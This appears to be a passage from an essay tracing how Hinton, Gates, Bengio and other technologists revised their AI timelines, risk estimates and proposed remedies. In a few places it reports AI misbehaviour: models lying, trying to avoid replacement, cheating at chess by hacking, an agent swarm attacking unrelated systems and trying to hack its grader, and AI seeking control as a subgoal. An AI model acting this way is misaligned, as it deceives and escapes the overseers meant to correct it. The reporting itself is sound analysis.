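On 1 May, Metz's article in *The New York Times* announced that Hinton had resigned from Google, where he had given notice in April. Metz wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Readers could easily conclude that he had quit in order to criticise them, and Hinton corrected this in a tweet. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought "has acted very responsibly",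 according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

His other interviews that week support the correction. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he called the company a "proper steward" of the technology. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and Fortune (2023) quotes the rest of his explanation: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Age was another reason. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he called his reasons "complicated" and mentioned that he was 75 and finding technical work harder and harder.

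Reports of Hinton's regret also changed as they were repeated. Metz wrote that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work. The headline of Prakash's article left out that qualification. Hinton told The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets", and said that the decision to work on AI may have turned out unfortunate but was wise at the time.

#### A new range and a new emphasis

Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, which Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton* dates to 3 May. He hedged this estimate, but most reports left the hedges out. A Guardian article reposted by Technology Times quotes him as saying that he would not rule out either "a year or two" or 100 years.

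By the end of the month, public radio listeners heard only the near end of his range. In a transcript from KUNC (2023), a Colorado station, he says such AI is "maybe only five years away". The far end was still 2043, as it had been in March, when he had already allowed for five years. Comparing only this quotation with the "20 years or less" of March would make his forecast seem to have dropped by 15 years in three months.

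The larger change that spring was in the dangers he talked about. In May he still worried about fake pictures, lost jobs and "bad actors", but he also told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" about machines getting control over people. He reasoned that a capable AI will break a task into smaller goals, and because more control helps with nearly any task, the AI may seek control even though nobody asked it to. MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave that May quotes him as saying that an AI will "very quickly realize" that more control helps.

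His advice was less consistent. He said that companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. Yet he refused to sign the pause letter and called a pause "utterly unrealistic", because China would not stop if the United States did (Fortune, 2023). On 5 May he tweeted that development should continue because the possible benefits were so large (Fortune, 2023). Most likely, he thought waiting would be wise but did not believe that anyone would wait. He did sign the extinction statement of 30 May, which proposed no remedy.

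### An "acceleration" that moved the dates later

In April 2025 Hinton sat down again with Brook Silva-Braga, the CBS interviewer of March 2023, and said superintelligence could arrive in 4 to 19 years. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported this as "a significant acceleration". The smaller numbers do make it look like one, but the interview took place two years later:

- 5 to 20 years, counted from 2023, means 2028 to 2043.
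- 4 to 19 years, counted from 2025, means 2029 to 2044.

Both ends of the range had moved one year later. If Hinton had kept his 2023 dates exactly, he would have said "3 to 18 years". He may have arrived at "4 to 19" by subtracting one year from "5 to 20" because he remembered making that forecast about a year earlier.

The table converts his timelines the same way. For the two rows on his earlier views, the count starts in 2022, the year Metz says Hinton's view changed.

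| When he said it | What he was dating | His estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI, in the full sense | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| March 2023, looking back | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | About 2042 to 2072 |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023, looking back | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years, or longer | About 2052 to 2072, or later |
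| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Late May 2023 | AI smarter than people | "Maybe only five years" | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | "A good chance" within 10 years | By 2035 |
| October 2026 | End of the time left to prepare | One or two years | 2027 to 2028 |
| November 2026 | A large accident that AI could cause | Within a year | By late 2027 |
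| November 2026 | Finding out whether people can manage the risks | Within a decade | By 2036 |

In PPC Land's defence, Hinton said in the interview that AI had developed "even faster than I thought". He also gave "a good chance" of superintelligence in 10 years or less, which he had not said in 2023. But his 2023 range already came close to implying it. If he had spread his guess evenly over the 15 years from 2028 to 2043, the chance of superintelligence before 2035 would have been 7 in 15, or about 47%. "A good chance" might mean 50% or 70%, so he may have become somewhat more confident that superintelligence will arrive in the earlier part of the range. That would be a much smaller change than the headline numbers suggest.

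The other possible defence is that the target had become harder. "Superintelligence" in 2025 is a higher bar than "general-purpose AI" in March 2023, and someone who gives the same date for a harder achievement now expects faster progress. This defence works for the March interview, which PPC Land used for comparison, but it is weaker for May 2023, when Hinton was already asking people to imagine a machine as far above them in intelligence as they are above a frog.

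Hinton made the biggest change to his timeline before May 2023, moving it from 2070 or later to a range ending in 2043. His dates barely changed over the next two years.

### From "not inconceivable" to 10 to 20%

Hinton's probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), has a similar history. He would not give one in March 2023. According to DoNews' Chinese article *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, later that year he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 10%, and then at 10 to 20%. The article treats the difference as a rise.

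In the April 2025 interview, Hinton called his 10 to 20% estimate "just a wild guess". He was more confident of a much weaker claim, that most experts would put the probability "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He was estimating the chance that AI eventually takes control from people, which need not kill them. By October 2026, newspapers were applying the same 10 to 20% to the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades (for example, Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The two figures should differ, because a takeover that leaves people alive counts only towards the first. Since they are the same, this suggests that Hinton uses the number as a rough expression of alarm.

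Hinton more or less confirmed this when he answered criticism from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that month. He told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

Eight days later he appeared to give a figure at least ten times smaller. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview from a science festival in Tenerife, quotes him in its headline as saying "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". This isn't clear evidence that he changed his mind, because he may have meant 1% as a minimum, as he had in 2025, or been talking about a narrower kind of disaster. In November, when a Channel 4 journalist asked whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence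 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Few people would ordinarily call a 1% chance significant, though for human extinction it arguably is.

### Mothers and babies

In April 2025 Hinton had no solution to the problem of controlling AI. He wanted companies to use about a third of their computing power for safety research and to stop publishing their models' weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. He compared the weights to fissile material because anyone who has them can adapt a powerful model for perhaps a few million dollars, instead of the hundreds of millions it costs to train one. He admitted that the main reason he did not despair was that he struggled to take the danger seriously himself. But he had spread his savings across several banks in case of a cyberattack.

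That August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers build something like "maternal instincts" into AI. He argued that people would not be able to dominate machines much smarter than themselves, and that the one familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In his view, an AI that cared about people as a mother cares about her baby would not want to get rid of them.

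He had mentioned the same case to Khatchadourian ten years before. In 2015 he used the mother and baby as an exception to explain why control usually fails, because evolution had done the hardwiring and no one had done it for machines. In 2025 he treated the exception as a design goal, and he said in another interview that he was slightly more optimistic about building AI that cares about people. But he had not revised his basic argument about control. He made it in 2015, 2023 and April 2025, and he would make it again in November 2026.

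The hopeful tone didn't last in the newspapers either. In October 2026, IBTimes UK ran the headline *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which continues "unless robots are taught to 'care about us'". The full headline is Hinton's 2025 proposal with the emphasis on what happens if it fails.

In a podcast interview released on 6 October 2026 and described in Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), Hinton discussed how to teach a machine to care about people. He said developers cannot just write in a rule to love people, because a language model first learns from vast amounts of human writing, including the lies and the cruelty. Later training rewards the answers that people prefer, but a clever enough system may learn to give those answers without coming to care. He compared this to raising a child among liars and then telling the child to be honest. He suggested showing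 models more of the behaviour people want to keep at the start of training, and the bad behaviour only afterwards. He offered this as a direction for research and did not claim to know that it would work.

### Autumn 2026

On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators. Ten days later, in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported his warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton had described the same mechanism in May 2023, but with a less bleak result.

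The new element was a fairly concrete remedy. Huxiu reports that Hinton liked one idea at the briefing, regulating advanced AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A drug company must collect evidence that a new product is safe, and independent reviewers must accept that evidence before the product goes on sale. AI companies mostly release a model first and deal with the problems afterwards. Premarket approval would require them to show that a model is safe before releasing it to the public.

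Hinton did not want to stop AI and said no one could. He preferred to think of regulation as a steering wheel rather than a brake. But he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei an A for his plan to pace the development of the most powerful systems, and an A+ for the courage to propose it in public. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare, because AI was beginning to help build its successors. He meant that the time for writing rules and testing safeguards could run out by 2028, not that AI would destroy humanity by then.

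Hinton is still an enthusiastic user of AI. In the same interview he described asking GPT about the wake-sleep algorithm, a training method he had worked on 30 years earlier. The model found a flaw in his new idea, proposed an experiment, ran it and reported the results in minutes, work that would have taken a graduate student about a week. He thought young people who refuse to use AI out of fear were making a mistake.

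On 13 October he and several hundred other scientists signed an open letter on AI systems that can hack. Constantin reports that they asked for an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to record containment failures. Their request was narrower than the call to prohibit superintelligence that he had signed in October 2025.

Early in November, Hinton came closest in his recent record to making a dated forecast when he said that AI could cause a large accident within the next year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or power grids (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*). People will remember the warning if such an accident happens by late 2027, but he won't have been wrong if none does, because he said "could" and gave no probability. He also repeated that he was not a catastrophist, though he allowed that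 people might have been "better off never developing" AI, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*.

From 9 to 11 November he hosted the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto. (Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, calls them "inaugural", but the organiser, the AI Safety Foundation, bills them in *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* as that year's edition of a series.) Paul Christiano, the guest lecturer, made the most widely repeated remark, a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which should not be counted as part of Hinton's record. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Field reports no new range of years from him.

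Hinton's proposed remedy therefore changed more than his other claims between 2023 and 2026. Kennedy places him "definitely" in the camp that wants to slow AI down fast, which goes a little further than what he said in October. She also reports that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first. In 2023 he had himself cited China to explain why a pause was hopeless. The two positions are compatible, since he could expect a race and still reject it as an excuse for carrying on. But by 2026 he was asking governments to do something about the race, which he had treated in 2023 as a fact that settled the matter.

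### What he remembers thinking

In 2023 Hinton remembered his earlier timeline fairly accurately, though as slightly shorter than the 2015 record. He recalled it as 20 to 50 years, or 30 to 50, and the longest of these just reaches the early 2070s when counted from 2023. In 2015 Khatchadourian had recorded his estimate as 2070 at the earliest, whereas an estimate of 30 to 50 years made then would have meant 2045 to 2065. Hinton may have brought his estimate forward in the years between, or he may have remembered it as less sceptical than it was. In either case he did not exaggerate his change of mind. Even the far end of his new range was 27 years earlier than 2070.

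His memory of how he saw the dangers is less reliable. He told The Spectator in 2023 that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, while the risks were "a long way off and not certain". At the 2026 lectures he said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks smarter than people would be a good thing. His remarks in 2015 also treated the risks as distant, but they did not show confidence in a good result. He told Bostrom that governments would terrorise people with AI, and he told Khatchadourian that the less intelligent party seldom stays in control.

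He may have been describing the mood of his field more than his own opinion, or he may have held both views at once, which is easy when a danger seems 55 years away. Metz's article ends with a detail that fits the 2015 record better. When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with something "technically sweet", but he had stopped doing so by 2023.

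## Other technologists who turned, stayed put or moved back

Gates and Hinton are well-known cases because they changed their predictions, so their records cannot show whether changing was typical. This section therefore compares them with people of similar knowledge or standing, whatever those people came to think. Yoshua Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter and Yann LeCun are researchers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs. Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy were already arguing about superhuman machines in 2000.

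### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and LeCun for their work on neural networks. In January 2016 he thought fears of a machine takeover were overblown. *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016) quotes him as saying that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made" and that machines were "still so stupid". He dismissed the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself, because machines learned slowly from millions of examples and only in narrow ways. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

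In the same interview he said that to really understand language, a machine would have to read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, as a person would. He thought that was still far off. His calm therefore depended partly on a claim about capability that later events could disprove, and ChatGPT did much to disprove it.

In 2019 Bengio supported an international treaty against killer robots but dismissed the "Terminator scenario", according to Gulf News. That year he also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a distant future. He acted on it about four years later.

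In 2023 Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". That meant 2028 to 2043, the same range Hinton gave that May. Bengio's version is more useful because it allows a 10% chance that the true date falls outside the range. He had first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned better still, probably without any fundamental change in design beyond more computing power and training. He signed the pause letter that spring. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that.

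On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research group (LawZero, 2025). In *Introducing LawZero*, he cited among his reasons tests in which AI models had lied, cheated at chess by hacking the computer, or tried to avoid being replaced. The group is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict but given no goals of its own. It could check other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the estimate was high.

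By January 2026 this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes him as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio that April, reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it could arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast.

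Headlines in autumn 2026 made it seem that Bengio had lost his optimism. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published on 9 September, Bengio (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control", as The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* on 24 November.

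But Bengio had not changed his mind again. In January he was hopeful that a safe design exists, and in the autumn he was alarmed by what companies were building in the meantime. He expressed both views on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, calling the dangers "real and imminent" and saying he was confident that people can create AI that stays under their control. By then LawZero had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to try to build such AI.

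His proposed remedy had also become stricter. He asked the Council for licensing, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". Hinton's comparison with drug approval that month covered only release to the public, not training.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In it he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and so could do more than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

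He publicly changed his position in a podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post, dates the interview to 29 June 2023. He had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Then programs mastered chess, Go, translation and finally conversation. He told Kim that people would soon be "eclipsed". Asked how soon, he said that part of him said five years, part said 20 and part had no idea. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he did not claim to know whether it would.

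Hofstadter had held this fear for years, and the claim he changed most was how soon it would come true. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 where he told a room of engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." He was afraid that machines would leave people behind and that minds like Chopin's would turn out to be easy to copy, but he was very sceptical that any of this would happen soon. According to the same forum post, he went on criticising GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, in public. Anyone who followed only his articles would have taken him for a settled sceptic until 2023.

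Hofstadter was still critical of chatbots. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat them as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. That criticism is consistent with his fear of AI, since a system can be unreliable now and still be improving fast enough to frighten someone.

In June 2025 Hofstadter was still "very frightened" but could not give a time frame, according to Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*. He mentioned his essay "Who will be we, in 2493?", written in about 1993, on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". A few years after writing it he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered about 2033. The date went from 500 years away to eight, which is an unusually clear record of how much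 closer the question came to feel to him, though it isn't a forecast.

### Sam Altman and Elon Musk

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, he asked governments to regulate its development. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, which became one of the leading companies building such intelligence.

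Since then he has hardly changed his view of what AI will be able to do, but he has gone back and forth on what should be done about it. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and signed the extinction statement. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, is mostly boosterism. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and expected systems that produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful physical work in 2027. He still listed making AI do what people want as a problem to solve first. By September 2026 he supported a slowdown. His December interview again combined boosterism and caution.

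Musk moved in more directions, mostly through his actions. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he told an MIT audience that "we are summoning the demon". (Knight's interview with Bengio gives the phrase as "unleash the demon".) He funded AI safety research and helped found OpenAI, but left its board in 2018.

In March 2023 Musk signed the pause letter, as did Bengio. Musk had already incorporated a new AI company, xAI, on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, and he announced it in July. xAI later trained models of the kind covered by the proposed pause. Musk still described AI as dangerous in March 2024, when he put the chance that it ends humanity at 10 or 20% and said he probably agreed with Hinton. He had given up on other people stopping, or on waiting for them to stop. A reader who judged his stance by his companies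 alone would miss that he had voiced this fear for ten years.

#### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

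Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

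That puts the danger between March and September 2027. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported only the early end of that range, "as soon as six months from now", as reporters had done with Hinton's range in 2023. Amodei was also describing what such a swarm could do, and he gave no probability that it would.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check its safety practices.
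2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, someone could reject the 2023 letter and support the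 2026 call without changing their mind about how dangerous AI would eventually be.

Within nine hours, three of Amodei's main rivals had publicly agreed with him. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed one in March 2023.

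Like the signatures on the pause letter, these endorsements are fairly thin evidence about the remedy. The three rivals backed a general direction, but none of their statements that day included a date or a limit. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know their support was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Bengio is far more worried about AI than Sacks, but he made much the same point to the Security Council: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

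Amodei argued that a voluntary slowdown has a limit, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies if those companies gave up more time than their lead over China. In November he followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic.

### Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang

LeCun led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, for most of this period. In early 2016 his views were close to Bengio's. A reader called Vika, commenting on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), wrote that both men thought advanced AI was far from imminent. Only Bengio later changed his mind. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) describes numerous debates on the subject, many of them with "my friend Yann LeCun". In January 2026 Goldman reported that LeCun did not think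 today's systems posed catastrophic risks.

He argues that current language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, so making them bigger will not produce human-level AI. He also argues that a desire to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build limits into a machine's objectives. The first argument has become harder to defend as models of this kind have taken on long tasks and produced new mathematics, but the second could hold even if the first is wrong.

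In October 2024, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which allows for a date around 2034, well inside the range that Bengio and Hinton had given. He disagrees with them mainly about whether people will be able to control such machines.

Huang has been just as consistent, though over a shorter record. In November 2023 he said that AI would pass a broad range of human tests within five years, or by late 2028. He dismissed extinction warnings in October 2026, which fits with that earlier prediction.

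### Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy

Kurzweil has held to the same dates for longer than anyone else in the group. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity at 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 1999 most researchers thought 2029 was absurdly early. By 2023 Hinton had brought his own forecast forward by decades, and its range included 2029.

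Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson from the same forecasts. After meeting Kurzweil in 1998, he read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication and was shaken. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he accepted that computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030, enough to make intelligent robots possible. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could cause unlimited harm. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up some kinds of research altogether, which went further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

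The essay also reports Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Taken literally, that allows for almost a 50% chance of failure, even though Kurzweil is known as the field's great optimist. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is much lower. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they show that the labels "booster" and "alarmist" are a poor guide to the probability a person has in mind.

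That month Hofstadter chaired a public debate at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil and Joy both took part.

### The eight records compared

| Person | Earliest dated statement | Latest from 2025 or 2026 | Claims that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | January 2016: machines "so stupid", misuse the greater worry | November 2026: "racing towards huge dangers" | Capability, date, danger and remedy |
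| Hofstadter | 1979: no chess-only program will beat everyone | June 2025: "very frightened", no time frame | Capability and date; the fear was private by 2014 |
| Altman | February 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | December 2026: "on the eve of the singularity", with limits on self-improving AI | Remedy, several times |
| Musk | August 2014: "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | September 2026: "Dario is right" | Remedy, several times |
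| LeCun | Early 2016: advanced AI far from imminent (second-hand) | January 2026: no catastrophic risk from today's systems | None clearly |
| Huang | November 2023: AI passes most human tests by 2028 | October 2026: extinction warnings are unscientific | None |
| Kurzweil | 1999: human-level AI by 2029 | 2025: still 2029, and 2045 for the singularity | None |
| Joy | April 2000: give up the most dangerous research | Nothing comparable to the 2000 essay | None on record |

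Of the eight people in the table, only Bengio and Hofstadter went from public doubt to public alarm as the popular story describes. Two in eight can't be treated as a general rate, because these people are famous, several of them for their opinions on this subject. The table does show that understanding the technology didn't make turning inevitable, since LeCun understands it as well as Bengio and Hinton do and did not turn. The three shared a prize for the same body of work and saw the same models appear in the same months. They still split two to one, so quoting any one of them as the voice of the experts hides the disagreement.

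ChatGPT can't have caused the fear in general either. Joy published his warning 22 years before its release, Musk and Altman published theirs seven or eight years before, and Hofstadter was privately frightened by 2014. But the new chatbots did change when several people expected the danger to arrive. Bengio and Hofstadter both shortened their estimates from centuries, or close to it, to within about 20 years, and Hinton had made a similar change by that spring.

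The three experts' agreement on "5 to 20 years" should count for less than three independent estimates would, because some of them had heard Hinton's views. Bengio's 2023 essay cites a talk by Hinton on why digital minds would overtake human ones, and Hofstadter told Kim that he had watched an interview with Hinton. Musk took his 10 or 20% from Hinton too, so that number isn't independent either. Each of them also had his own reasons, and Bengio had spent over two years on research that bore directly on the question.

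## Testing the reasons Gates and Hinton give for changing their minds

Gates and Hinton both say that evidence about AI changed their minds. To check this, it helps to ask whether they said beforehand what would change their minds, whether the timing of the change fits the evidence, and whether other people who saw the same evidence also changed their views. The first question matters most, because anyone can find a good reason afterwards for a view they already hold.

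### Gates and the biology exam

Gates did name a milestone in advance. In a 2017 Reddit question session, he was asked which advance he most wanted to see in his lifetime. According to the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for*, he answered that the big milestone was for computers to "read and understand information like humans do". He added that computers could not yet read a textbook and pass a test because they could not represent knowledge.

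Five years later he gave OpenAI almost exactly that task, the biology exam. In his March 2023 essay, Gates writes that he chose it because it requires critical thinking as well as recall. He asked for a model that could answer questions it had not been specifically trained on. He expected the work to take two or three years, but OpenAI was ready by September 2022. Besides the multiple-choice questions, the model answered six open-ended ones, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the highest score. The group then asked what it would say to the father of a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given.

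This is the best-supported reason either man gives. Gates stated the milestone years before a machine reached it, and his enthusiasm rose soon after one did. Other people who saw the new models, including Bengio and Hofstadter, also raised their estimates of what AI could do. One weakness is that Gates gave his account of the challenge, including the estimate of two or three years, after he knew the result.

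But the exam can only explain a change of mind about AI's capabilities. In 2017 Gates had described the milestone as something to hope for, not as a warning sign. In his essay about the exam, he wrote that the recent breakthroughs had not brought "strong" AI substantially closer, and that the key step towards it might be a decade or a century away, anywhere from 2033 to 2123. In July 2023, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that he was still dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. The exam therefore can't explain his alarm of August 2026, which came almost four years after he saw the result.

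### The thresholds Gates says AI is crossing

Gates gives newer evidence for his change of mind in 2026. In an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, he added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to the shocks of 1980 and 2022. He had looked at it closely that year and found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding, the subject he knows best. The timing fits, since his letter that January was still optimistic. But Claude Code is again evidence about capability, and in January he had already predicted that AI would pass human ability.

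He bases his case about danger on five thresholds that he told GeekWire the industry is in the process of crossing. He was even blunter about loss of control on GeekWire's podcast, where he said, "we're seeing lack of control."

He was more careful in the essay he published that week. The table sets each threshold beside what Gates wrote about it there.

| Threshold | What Gates wrote in the essay |
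|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to build a bioweapon | AI "will make it much easier" to find such information and act on it |
| AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack | AI capabilities "are starting to be used" for this |
| People become emotionally dependent on machines | AI companions have "the potential to become highly addictive" |
| AI wipes out large numbers of jobs | White-collar jobs are "already being hit modestly" |
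| People lose control of the technology | AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend" |

"In the process of crossing" fairly summarizes what he wrote about cyberattacks and unintended behaviour, but it overstates what he wrote about jobs. There he described a modest effect so far and expected a much larger one.

Gates also relied on thresholds that other people had set. He had not committed beforehand to changing his view if AI crossed them, and he did not tell GeekWire who had set them or how anyone would know when AI had crossed one. Gates himself made a similar complaint about the White House's voluntary testing programme, asking, "What is the threshold that's being examined?"

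On loss of control, Gates cited the opinion of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had said on a podcast on 11 August that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against the people who made them. Gates found it alarming that specialists were saying this, and he published his essay about two weeks later.

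Gates also told GeekWire that writing the essay made him more worried. People can learn a lot by setting known facts side by side, but if that is what happened here, the facts were not new and he could have reached the same conclusion earlier.

Another test is whether other people with the same evidence reached the same conclusion. Gates said that all the AI leaders he knew were privately worried, "basically everybody but Elon". Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but 17 days after the essay appeared, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all publicly supported a slowdown, and so did Musk. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Altman and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 or 2015 and so were not newly worried. Huang, who also has inside knowledge of the industry, continued to dismiss warnings of extinction.

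### Hinton's case for digital minds

Hinton's main explanation is that he came to believe digital computers have an advantage over brains. He gave the argument in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023, which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). It runs as follows:

1. On digital hardware, engineers can run exactly the same network, with the same weights (connection strengths), on many machines.
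2. Each copy can learn from different data at the same time.
3. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it has seen. All the copies then make the average of those changes, so each gains from data it never saw.
4. Brains cannot do this, because everyone's connections are different. A student has to learn by imitating what a teacher says and does, which is slow, and what a brain knows dies with it.
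5. Digital networks can also use backpropagation, a training method that traces an error back through the network to find how each connection should change. Hinton thinks it works far better at large scale than any method yet found for brain-like hardware.

Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He acknowledged that it needs much more energy.

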